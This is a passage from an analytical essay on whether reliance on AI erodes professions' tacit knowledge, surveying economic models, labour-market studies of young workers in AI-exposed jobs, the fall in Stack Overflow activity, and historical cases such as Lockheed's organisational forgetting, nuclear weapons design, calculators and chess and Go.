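General knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, though it may settle at a low level. Enthusiasts who kept contributing regardless of the reward would have the same effect. In the example, if human contributions fell from 5 to 2 but AI added 3, the stock would stay at 5.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. The extension only partly answers this objection, because it holds S fixed while AI's personal advice improves, and the same technical progress is likely to improve both. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to contribute most where a computer can check the answer, as in games, the search for faster algorithms and formal mathematical proofs. A new way of managing a chronic illness or organising a firm is much harder to check.

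They suggest that a regulator could deliberately make AI's personal advice less accurate. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first suspend the advice until that knowledge recovered. The critique calls this politically infeasible. For example, a hospital would have to tell a patient that its AI could have given better advice but the law forbade it. Both papers favour improving how human knowledge is pooled, which always makes people better off in the model.

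### Do the models describe the same danger?

| Model | How people learn | What AI changes | What could prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ide | By working beside an expert | The best experts need fewer novices | Experts run more projects, or novices get new tasks |
| Garicano and Rayo | From an expert, in return for their labour | Juniors' early work loses its value | Trained people become much more productive than AI |
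| Afrouzi and colleagues | By doing tasks | Juniors lose old tasks but may gain new ones | Managers create enough new tasks |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | By working on their own problems | AI advice makes effort less worthwhile | People pool what they learn more effectively |

These models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same workplace. At a law firm, for example, AI might take over more than half of each junior's drafting while the juniors keep working beside the same partners. The juniors would still inherit all of the partners' skill in Ide's model, but in the model of Afrouzi and colleagues they would learn less because they do fewer tasks.

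The evidence suggests that both practice and contact with experts matter. Most of the surgical residents Beane studied stood beside an expert for hours but got little time at the controls, and did not become competent. The laser builders Collins studied needed contact with someone who had already built a laser, but they did not need years of routine work. A model in which people needed both practice and contact could produce larger losses than any of these models, since AI might reduce both at once.

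The model of knowledge collapse also concerns explicit rather than tacit knowledge. In the model, each generation inherits all general knowledge without effort. That assumption is reasonable for knowledge people can read, such as a programmer's posted explanation, but tacit knowledge doesn't spread so easily. A society could therefore keep an excellent stock of written knowledge and still run short of people who can apply it.

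All four models assume that people learn by working and that AI can reduce this learning, so they add no evidence for the earlier premises. They show that if those premises hold, small private decisions can have large collective effects that markets won't necessarily correct. Afrouzi and colleagues cite Shen and Tamkin's experiment with software developers as support, but that experiment found a learning loss from a single session with an unfamiliar library.

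### Could anyone pay for the training?

In these models, training disappears largely because the people who benefit don't pay for it. Novices can't afford to, and firms don't because part of the benefit goes to rivals. Much of the loss might be avoidable if someone else paid.

Kellogg Insight describes agreements under which novices would pay for their training by working for lower wages for an extended period afterward. This makes training safer for the firm, but it ties people to an employer for years, even if it is a bad one. Novices could also borrow, as law and medical students already do, often with government backing, even though no lender can check their tacit knowledge. If novices in Ide's model could borrow to pay the best experts, those experts would keep the training places that were worth more than the automation.

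Garicano suggests that rival firms share the cost of training through industry-wide consortiums. A member that loses a trainee to another member would then have paid only part of that cost. But a firm outside the consortium could still hire members' trainees without contributing.

Governments can also help pay for training. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training that develops judgement. The design of such a subsidy matters. In the example with 40 novices, everyone already had a job, so a payment for each junior hired could have gone to weak mentors as easily as to strong ones. Ide recommends subsidising posts that give juniors access to high-quality mentors, but officials would have to judge which mentors are good.

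A training subsidy may also preserve trainees' posts without giving them enough practice. The residents in Beane's study had training posts at leading hospitals, but their supervisors kept the controls. A hospital or law firm that takes a subsidy would need to show that its trainees do some of the work themselves.

A general tax on AI could make things worse because, as Afrouzi and colleagues point out, it would discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks as well as to automate existing ones. They recommend taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidising spending on new ones at the same rate. A tax office would find it hard to tell the two uses apart, since a firm might use the same AI subscription to replace an analyst and to design a new service.

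Universities could do more of the training. Garicano wants students to leave university able to outperform the AI that replaces junior work, and Rayo recommends teaching broad principles that apply to many kinds of work. This would help with explicit knowledge, but universities would also need to provide realistic practice with feedback to teach tacit knowledge. They would have to keep raising the standard as AI improved, and students might have to pay for years of learning that employers once paid them to do.

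### Could AI pass on tacit knowledge?

Machines in Ide's main model do routine tasks but have no expertise to pass on. Ide acknowledges that AI may be different, because it can learn tacit knowledge from examples and apply it widely. The AI customer support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied seems to have passed on some of the best agents' habits.

Suppose the 20 novices with weaker mentors also practised with an AI system that had learned from the strong experts. If this closed half the gap, they would reach a skill of 1.5, and the next generation would average 1.75 instead of 1.5. If it closed the whole gap, automation would not lower the average. AI could even spread good methods faster than mentors do. In Ide's model, an outstanding expert's methods take several generations to reach everyone, but a firm can give all its staff a new AI system in a day.

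To prevent a collective loss of skill, the AI would have to teach people as well as do the work for them. A system that drafted every contract as well as the best partner would keep a law firm's output high while its juniors learned little. The school experiments suggest that the same AI can teach well or badly depending on its instructions, but firms that want contracts finished quickly have little reason to choose a slower version that teaches well.

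AI is also limited to learning from what people have recorded. Law firms and call centres keep drafts, corrections and conversations, which give it plenty to learn from. There are far fewer records of how a nurse notices that a baby looks wrong, or why a partner decided not to send a letter.

People may also learn less when they all learn from the same AI system. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI that pools what people know and feeds it back to them. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning. Replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one subject. If the AI updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves learning. A profession might therefore do better with several specialised AI tutors than with one shared general assistant.

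## Are there signs of a collective loss yet?

In the economic models, the worst damage comes a generation after people start relying on AI, but chatbots have been in wide use for only four years. Nobody measures how much tacit knowledge a profession holds, so any evidence of a collective loss has to be indirect. Most of it concerns the entry-level jobs where beginners usually gain that knowledge.

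### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much LLMs could take over or speed up their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

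In the two most exposed groups, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10 per cent. The exposed occupations now have 89 young workers for every 100 they had at the start, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 they would have if they had kept pace. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms has grown.

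Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks for them rather than help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also made a rough index of how much each occupation depends on tacit knowledge, and found that mid-career and senior employment grew faster in occupations that depend on it more. Employers may therefore value tacit knowledge more while hiring fewer of the people who could acquire it.

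Occupations more exposed to AI also differ from others in ways that could affect employment, so isolating AI's effect means ruling those out. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer jobs, and when they adjust for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. But it shrinks when they adjust for education. Among firms they could follow from 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by only 9 points after they accounted for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. The adjusted figure understates AI's effect if graduates' jobs are scarce because AI can do them, but the unadjusted figure overstates it if they are scarce because the pandemic disrupted students' education. The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured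 what AI caused.

The sample also contains too many large firms to represent the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data. In a large Census Bureau survey it was only 2 points, which could be chance. But in professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. These industries include many of the office jobs in which juniors learn from seniors, so the decline there matters more for this argument than the national average.

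### Firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared firms instead of occupations. The latest version, from May 2026, uses LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements for about 281,000 American firms. It counted a firm as an adopter if, by March 2025, the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 10,433 firms had, but they were large and accounted for 16 per cent of the jobs in the data.

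Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters it fell by about 9 per cent at adopters relative to the others, while senior employment kept growing. The researchers also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, to rule out a bad year for the whole firm as the explanation, and again found a relative fall of about 9 per cent. As in the payroll data, the fall came mainly from slower hiring.

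Adopters also became less likely to list AI-exposed tasks in advertisements for junior posts, but not for senior ones. This is fairly direct evidence for the claim's second premise, that AI removes routine learning tasks from beginners. However, the result for juniors is only borderline statistically significant, and job advertisements are only a rough guide to the work people do.

The decline began in early 2023, but fewer than one in ten of the adopters had advertised an AI post by the end of 2022. This makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI already doing juniors' work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, in which case they may hire again if AI does less than they expected. Alternatively, firms that would later adopt AI may have needed fewer juniors for some other reason.

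A second analysis makes that less likely. The researchers lined up firms by the date of their first AI advertisement and found no significant difference in junior employment in the two years before that date. About six months after it, junior employment began to fall, and after two years it was 8 per cent lower. The researchers can't say how many junior jobs the economy lost, because people the adopters didn't hire may have found similar work elsewhere.

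These losses can be consistent with the trials in which AI helped beginners most. Lichtinger explains in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that such trials give everyone the same task, whereas juniors and seniors normally do different ones. Trials also can't measure the loss of jobs that firms never advertised. For instance, the customer support agents who kept part of their gains from AI during outages had all been hired already.

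### Was the decline already under way?

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough case against AI as the cause. It uses monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to be out of work. The risk in AI-exposed occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its release. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were also slower than earlier graduates to enter exposed jobs, and this gap too opened before ChatGPT. These graduates were under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, so the problem was not specific to work that AI can do.

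Several other things changed around then. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022. A tax change made developers more expensive to employ, and remote work may have made beginners less attractive to hire. When Frank and colleagues allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. But interest rates and AI use both rose in 2023, so their effects are hard to separate statistically.

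Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates do not explain the fall in entry-level hiring well. In their payroll paper, they add that AI-exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to rates than work such as construction, and that the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising. However, their measure of rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

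Earlier over-hiring can explain only part of the decline in the payroll data. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed. By November 2022 it had returned to roughly its earlier level. A correction for over-hiring explains that return, but not why employment kept falling for more than three years afterward, to about 17 points below the earlier level.

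Both sets of data could be accurate. A new graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so a firm that stops recruiting graduates barely affects the series that Frank and colleagues used. The payroll decline comes mostly from firms not hiring people like this.

Government employment records support the view that something changed in late 2022. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, the economist Lee Tucker found that in the industries most exposed to AI, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. Ten quarters later, employment of this age group in those industries was 12 per cent lower. Tucker estimated that interest rates account for at most a quarter of the relative decline, but also found that some trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic.

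Evidence from job advertisements is mixed. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, found little sign of a distinct fall in demand due to AI. Frank and colleagues add that advertisements for junior and senior posts in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates in the New York analysis. In Texas, however, the Dallas Fed found that the more exposed firms had cut advertisements by 5 to 6 per cent by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9 per cent by early 2026.

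The newest unemployment figures are more reassuring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a national household survey with data through August 2026. It found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. This held even when graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one were counted. However, the paper compared summer 2026 with the four previous summers, so it would understate a slow worsening since 2022.

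Recent graduates have a higher unemployment rate than workers in general, according to New York Fed figures reported in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026). But *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) reports that their rate overtook the general rate in early 2019, although the gap is now the widest on record. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, notes in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has also risen among young workers without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause.

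Unemployment is a poor measure of lost learning, because a graduate who hoped to become a financial analyst and now works in a shop counts as employed but gets none of an analyst's practice. Payroll and government records provide good evidence that fewer young people are entering office jobs exposed to AI. AI probably explains some of this, since over-hiring and interest rates don't seem to account for all of it, but estimates of AI's share depend heavily on how researchers treat education.

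### From fewer jobs to less skill

If fewer people enter a profession, fewer practise its routine work, but none of these series measures what the remaining juniors can do. They might learn more than their predecessors if each gets more of a senior's time, or less if AI has taken over the tasks that used to teach them. At the AI-adopting firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, juniors became slightly more likely to be promoted, perhaps because they learned faster or because firms had to fill senior posts from a smaller pool.

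Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that some of the missing juniors may have moved to firms outside their sample, which would often be smaller. Those juniors would still get practice, but in Ide's model of mentoring, moving novices away from the best experts is enough to slow growth. Payroll records can't show whether this is happening because they don't record who taught whom.

### The shrinking public forum

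Programmers used to post much of what they learned to Stack Overflow, a public website where people ask and answer technical questions. Users posted about 200,000 new questions a month at the site's peak in the mid-2010s, but only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. This is the kind of decline in shared knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues modelled.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had been falling gradually for years before ChatGPT, so the total fall overstates AI's effect. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) estimated the early effect by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT answered badly. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the comparison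 sites.

Much of what disappeared may have been repetition. Thousands of beginners run into the same error, and the site's moderators had long closed duplicate questions. When a chatbot answers one of these repeated questions, everyone saves time and the public loses nothing. The fall was also steepest for the most popular programming languages, which already had the largest stock of answers.

But some useful material has probably gone along with the beginners' questions and duplicates. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back on posting about as much as new ones, and readers' votes suggested that the quality of posts had not changed. If only beginners' questions and duplicates had gone, experienced users should have posted about as much as before, and the remaining posts should have been better on average. Votes are an imperfect measure of quality because they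 also depend on how many people see a post, and an answer to a rare question may be valuable to only a few people.

Some of the exchange may have moved elsewhere. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen (2024) found that programming communities on Reddit, where people also go to socialize and discuss, did not shrink as Stack Overflow did. Programmers also still publish code and discuss its faults in public. But their conversations with a chatbot are visible only to them and the company that runs it. If the company learns from those conversations, other users may get better answers, but nobody else can check or correct what it learned.

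None of this shows that programmers know less. The old answers are still online, and someone who solves a problem with AI may still understand the solution. The danger is that answers will go out of date as software changes, and fewer people will replace them. To find out how serious that is, researchers could sample faults in newly released software, check what share have a correct public explanation a year later, and compare that with the share for similar faults from before ChatGPT.

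### Tests of adults and students

Governments test some abilities directly, without AI. The Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. Compared with a decade earlier, average literacy had improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and had fallen or stayed the same everywhere else with comparable data. In the United States, it fell by about 12 points between 2017 and 2023, roughly a fifth of the usual spread in adults' scores.

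Chatbots can't have caused much of this, because ChatGPT came out while the testing was under way. They also can't have caused much of the decline in PISA, the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds. Between 2018 and 2022, average maths scores across OECD countries fell by about 15 points and reading scores by about 10, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 100. School closures probably contributed, but reading had been declining before the pandemic. The 2025 round is the first since chatbots became common, but comparing it with 2022 would mix the effects of AI with those of changing phone use and recovery from the closures.

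In early 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT appeared, American high school seniors had the lowest average reading score on their national test since it began in 1992. But weaker students' scores had been falling for about a decade, and the averages in reading and maths were each only about 3 points below 2019, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

That drop is small enough to rule out some large losses. If most American students had fallen about 0.7 standard deviations behind in each subject by 2024, as Strömberg and colleagues estimated for Chinese students who used AI, the national average would have dropped several times as far as it did. But if a third of students had lost about 0.2 standard deviations, as in the Turkish experiment, the average would have fallen by only 0.07, so a loss of that size could be present. Many students had also used AI for less than a year.

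Reading and arithmetic are very different from professional judgement, and few professions test judgement repeatedly. Airline pilots return to the simulator at least once a year, but a lawyer who has passed the bar exam normally never takes it again. Entrance exams cannot reveal deskilling among established members. They could reveal never-skilling only if they tested judgement, and newcomers usually take them before doing most of the work that builds it.

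### What employers say

When there are no tests, people often turn to surveys of managers. In 2026 the consultancy BCG asked 70 senior executives around the world about AI and skills. Half said they were already seeing deskilling in their organisations, and 53 per cent said junior staff were developing more slowly. Almost 90 per cent mentioned people relying on AI's output without challenging it.

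These are the executives' opinions, and they did not test anyone. Most senior managers rarely see a junior employee work without AI. Even if BCG had picked the executives at random, a sample of 70 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. People who have read about deskilling may be quicker to notice it. BCG may also have an interest in reporting deskilling, because it advises companies on problems like this one.

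The answers may still be useful as early warnings, because managers can notice things that nobody has measured. One executive described training days on which staff now generate content with AI instead of learning. At Shell, juniors must frame a problem and produce their own first analysis before they use AI. BCG reports that they ask better questions and progress faster towards independent work, but gives no figures. Shell could find out whether the rule works by introducing it in some teams before others and then testing both groups without AI.

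### How large and how delayed?

Even a sharp fall in recruitment takes decades to have its full effect on a profession. Suppose careers last 40 years, people take ten years to become experts, and the same number joined each year before 2023. Suppose also that from 2023, 19 per cent fewer people join each year, and nobody makes up the difference by joining later.

| Years since recruitment fell | Fall in the whole workforce | Fall in the number of experts |
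|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 40 | 19% | 19% |

At the end of 2026, this profession would have as many experts as before. Clients would notice nothing, and a survey might even find that average skill had improved, because beginners would make up a smaller share of the profession. The first shortage of experts would appear after 2033. If the beginners who did join were also learning less, new experts would be less skilled from about the same time.

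A loss among established experts could appear much sooner, since they can fall out of practice within months or years. But to be noticed, it would have to be large or affect work whose results someone already records. Hospitals that track how often doctors find growths in the bowel might notice if that rate fell by six percentage points across many clinics. No comparable figure exists for how often lawyers miss a harmful clause in a contract, and if AI catches most of these clauses, clients will have no reason to suspect that their lawyers would miss them without it.

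A profession could find out earlier whether its beginners are becoming less capable by testing them without AI at the same point in their training every year. It would need to test about 400 people from each year's intake to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two years. That is feasible for law, medicine or accounting, but most professions have no such scores from before 2023 to compare with.

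## Have communities lost or gained skill through tools before?

Some older changes in how people work, unlike AI, have been around for a generation or more, long enough for their effects to show. Some communities lost skill when their members practised less, and others became more skilled after machines could do the same task. None of these cases closely resembles an office that uses AI, so each is useful only as far as the conditions that led to the loss or gain also exist in such an office.

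### The factory that got slower

Between 1970 and 1984, Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners in California. Aircraft workers normally get faster with each plane, and at first Lockheed's did. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of labour, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours per plane began to rise. In *Learning and Forgetting*, the economist Lanier Benkard used Lockheed's records to work out why.

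Benkard's main explanation is *organisational forgetting*, meaning that a firm's stock of experience shrinks unless new work replaces what it loses:

K(t) = λ·K(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the factory's experience in month t, q(t−1) is the number of planes it finished the month before, and λ is the share of experience that survives each month. If λ were 1, no experience would be lost, and K would be the number of planes built so far. Benkard estimated λ at 0.96. At that rate, 61 per cent of the factory's experience survives a year (0.96^12), and half is gone after about 17 months (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.96). A simpler version of the model gave 0.952, at which half would be gone after 14 months.

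Doubling the factory's experience cut the labour each plane needed by about 35 per cent. On Benkard's figures, a factory that stopped production for a year and kept 61 per cent of its experience would need about 36 per cent more labour for the first plane after the break than for the last one before it. Lockheed never stopped for a year, but its output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year.

An organisation can evidently become less competent even if none of its current or former workers forget anything. When orders fell, Lockheed laid people off, and it often couldn't get the same people back when orders recovered. Its union contract also let senior workers take over junior workers' jobs during layoffs and gave existing staff priority for vacancies, so a single opening could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

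Later researchers found much less forgetting. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler explanations fit aircraft production at least as well. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they added strikes, parts shortages and demand for spares to the model. These factors accounted for most of the rise in costs on the MD-80, built by another aircraft maker, McDonnell Douglas, and reduced the role of forgetting at Lockheed. But they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute.

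They also found that costs rose slightly after strikes and soon returned to normal, which suggests that little skill was lost. But supervisors kept working on the production line during the strikes, and strikers usually come back. A strike is therefore a much milder test than a layoff that scatters the workforce.

Estimates of how quickly wartime shipyards lost experience have fallen even further. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut quotes César Hidalgo's summary, which says early researchers put the loss at 15 to 25 per cent a month. At 20 per cent, a yard would lose half its experience in about three months. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the US National Archives and found far lower rates, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3 to 6 per cent.

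Lockheed lost experience when its output fell, but AI could cause the same loss while output rises. For a law firm, q would be the number of contracts its lawyers draft themselves, not the number the firm sells. If q stays constant, K eventually settles at q/(1−λ). A firm that gave nine-tenths of its drafting to AI would therefore end up with a tenth of its former drafting experience, unless its lawyers also learned from checking the AI's drafts. Benkard's formula, like the power law of practice, describes speed and not judgement.

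### Could people uninvent nuclear weapons?

A factory can train new workers as long as someone there knows the job, but a very small profession may run out of people who can teach it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if nuclear weapons designers retired and nobody replaced them, the bomb would be partly "uninvented". The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted new weapons would have to rediscover much of what the designers had known.

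Their evidence, which MacKenzie also presents in *Knowing Machines* (1996), is partly historical. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the first atomic bomb. Within three years the Los Alamos laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, mainly because turning well-understood physics into a working device was so difficult. The Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to reproduce an American design, but still had to work out a great deal for themselves.

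MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former employees of weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said the programs left out important physics, so they needed judgement to know which results to trust. One designer had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and failed. New designers needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

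These interviewees had a reason to stress their judgement, because they faced a possible ban on the nuclear tests through which they had acquired it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also give three reasons not to overstate their conclusion. Future designers would know that a bomb was possible, which early ones did not. They could learn some of the skills from nuclear power and other industries. And a crude weapon might need much less expertise than the sophisticated ones governments have built. MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a gap of about two generations, so nobody has been able to test their prediction yet.

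The history of nuclear weapons design includes a period that more closely resembles AI-assisted work. From 1958 the United States stopped testing for three years, and designers relied more on their computer programs. One recalled that people began to believe the programs were "absolutely true" and "to lose touch with reality". A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. The designers were still using their skills every day, but they had lost the feedback that showed when the computer was wrong.

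The United States later had trouble reproducing Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish old warheads. The problems cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment programme by at least a year. The country's audit office concluded that the National Nuclear Security Administration had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records and almost all the expert staff had left. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes both that finding and a statement denying that the knowledge was lost but acknowledging that retirements made the work harder. In another article, the Center blames bad management rather than fading expertise.

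Both accounts could be right, since keeping records and replacing retiring experts are part of management. The agency eventually made Fogbank again, so the loss was expensive but temporary. This fits the broader view in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023), which treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

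Most professions are much less likely than weapons design to lose their skills. A country with hundreds of thousands of lawyers is unlikely to run out of people who can draft a contract. But large professions contain small specialities, such as a rare operation that only a few dozen surgeons perform. If AI or a robot took over most of that work, a handful of retirements could leave no one able to teach the operation.

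### Calculators in the classroom

People who think the worry about AI is exaggerated often compare it to the worry about pocket calculators. Researchers have tested the effects of calculators since the 1970s, and the results depend partly on whether students could use them in the test. The same is true of tool use in the programming studies that Maier and colleagues pooled.

*The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (1980) reviewed 34 studies of students from primary school to college. Students who had used calculators in class tended to compute better, especially if they also had them in the test. There was very little sign that they understood the concepts better.

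Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies of calculator use, paying particular attention to students' pencil-and-paper skills. Using calculators alongside ordinary lessons seemed to improve the average student's basic skills in every school year except the fourth, when children are nine or ten and sustained use seemed to hold those skills back. American children of that age are often still learning long multiplication and division, so the calculator may have replaced practice that older students had already had. The exception could also be a coincidence, since it appeared in only one year.

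Ellington's *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* is another meta-analysis, and its 2003 journal version covered 54 studies. Students who had learned with calculators did better at calculation and problem-solving when they could also use them in the test. The results were mixed when they couldn't, but Ellington found no evidence that calculators had hindered the students' skills.

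This did not settle the matter for everyone. The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up?* quotes a 2008 warning from the US National Mathematics Advisory Panel that fluency will suffer "to the degree that calculators impede the development of automaticity". The warning describes what would follow if calculators got in the way of practice, but not how often they do.

The calculator studies are good evidence that students can use a tool for years without losing the skill it replaces, provided they keep practising the skill too. They are weaker evidence about students who let the tool do the practice for them, because the gains Hembree and Dessart found came from combining calculators with traditional teaching, which included plenty of arithmetic by hand.

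A calculator also does a smaller part of the work than a chatbot. Suppose a student has to work out how many 40-seat buses a school needs for 130 pupils. With a calculator, the student still has to decide to divide and to round 3.25 up to four. A chatbot can read the problem, choose the method and explain why the answer is four. The Turkish students who used the open chatbot could hand over all these steps, and they did worse in the exam that followed.

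These studies compared students with others of the same age. Adults today may well be worse at long division than their grandparents were, but comparing two classes in the same year wouldn't show that.

### Chess and Go

Chess players began practising against computers long before computers could beat the best players. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied the chess computers people bought in the 1970s and 1980s. Because the computers spread gradually, Gaessler and Piezunka could compare players who had access to them with players who did not yet. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Training with AI* describes data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

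Players with access to chess computers did better in tournaments. Suitable practice opponents can be hard to find, and a computer was a useful substitute because it was always available. But Gaessler and Piezunka found that people who trained with computers did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes, because the machines did not make them.

Tournament players compete without a computer, so these results measure unaided performance. Practicing against a computer is also almost the opposite of having a chatbot write a report, because the player still has to choose every move. The computer only replaces the practice partner, which lets the player play more games than before.

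Players can also learn from modern chess programs, which show them where a game went wrong. Bilalić (2024) analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players in *Computers and chess masters* to see whether their play improved as the programs did. It improved fairly steadily over four decades, with no sudden jump when powerful programs arrived. Only the youngest top players made marked gains in the late 1990s, and the much stronger programs of the late 2010s had not clearly helped the very best players. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from other things, such as the internet and large databases of past games.

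The change in Go was much more abrupt. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Players could soon run very strong programs themselves and use them to analyze any position. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen, and compared the two.

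By this measure, the quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves improved. Players of all levels gained, but weaker professionals gained most, and younger ones gained more than older ones. Among the patent lawyers, by contrast, the experienced ones seemed to learn more from AI. But even a weaker Go professional is an expert, and can probably understand a program's suggestion better than a new lawyer can judge a draft.

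Some of the improvement in Go may be memorisation. Players score well on the measure by choosing moves that a strong program rates highly, and they study similar programs. They improved most in the opening, which is the easiest part of the game to memorise. But games soon reach positions that neither player has seen before, and from then on both have to work out their own moves.

At least some top players also practise without machines. Fraser, in *The Grandmasters Who Never Read a Chess Book*, cites an interview with Roman Vidonyak, who trains the grandmaster Javokhir Sindarov. Their training camps last 10 to 14 days, with eight hours a day at the board and no computer. One player's routine can't show that unaided practice is necessary, but his coach still considers it worth the time despite having access to superhuman programs.

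Chess and Go show that a community can become more skilled after machines overtake it. But players have an unusually strong reason to keep their own skill, because tournaments ban computer help and people want to see what humans can do. Hogg thinks of astrophysics similarly, but someone who hires a lawyer mostly wants a sound contract.

Correspondence chess would be a closer comparison with office work, because its players have days to choose each move and the main international federation lets them consult computers. Researchers could test these players without computers, and compare them with tournament players who started out equally strong, to see whether constant assistance had weakened their own play.

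### What happened to deskilled workers?

In most workplaces, employers are free to give tasks to machines. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s about whether Harry Braverman was right that management uses this power to make work less skilled.

Automatic machine tools are a well-known example. According to the historian David Noble, engineers after the Second World War had two ways to automate metal cutting. In one, the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements as he made the first part by hand, then repeated them. In the other, called numerical control, programmers wrote the instructions in an office. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it gave them more power over the machinists. MacKenzie uses Noble's work to argue that when people call a technology the best, we should ask "Best for whom?" Like the bomb-disposal robot that Beane described, machine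 tools could have kept skilled workers involved, so the machinists' loss was partly the result of a choice.

A study of machinists can't show what happened to the workforce as a whole. Paul Attewell's review *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) weighed the evidence for Braverman's thesis against changes in the mix of jobs. Some jobs came to require less skill, while employment grew in others that required more. Kenneth Spenner (1983) likewise separated changes in what a job involves from changes in how many people do it, because the two can move in opposite directions.

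Suppose that a firm has 80 machinists, whose work needs a skill of 5 on some scale, and 20 engineers, whose work needs 8. The average skill needed is 5.6. New machines then reduce the skill needed for the machinists' work to 4, and the firm changes its staff to 50 machinists and 50 engineers. Every remaining machinist has a less skilled job, but the average rises to 6.

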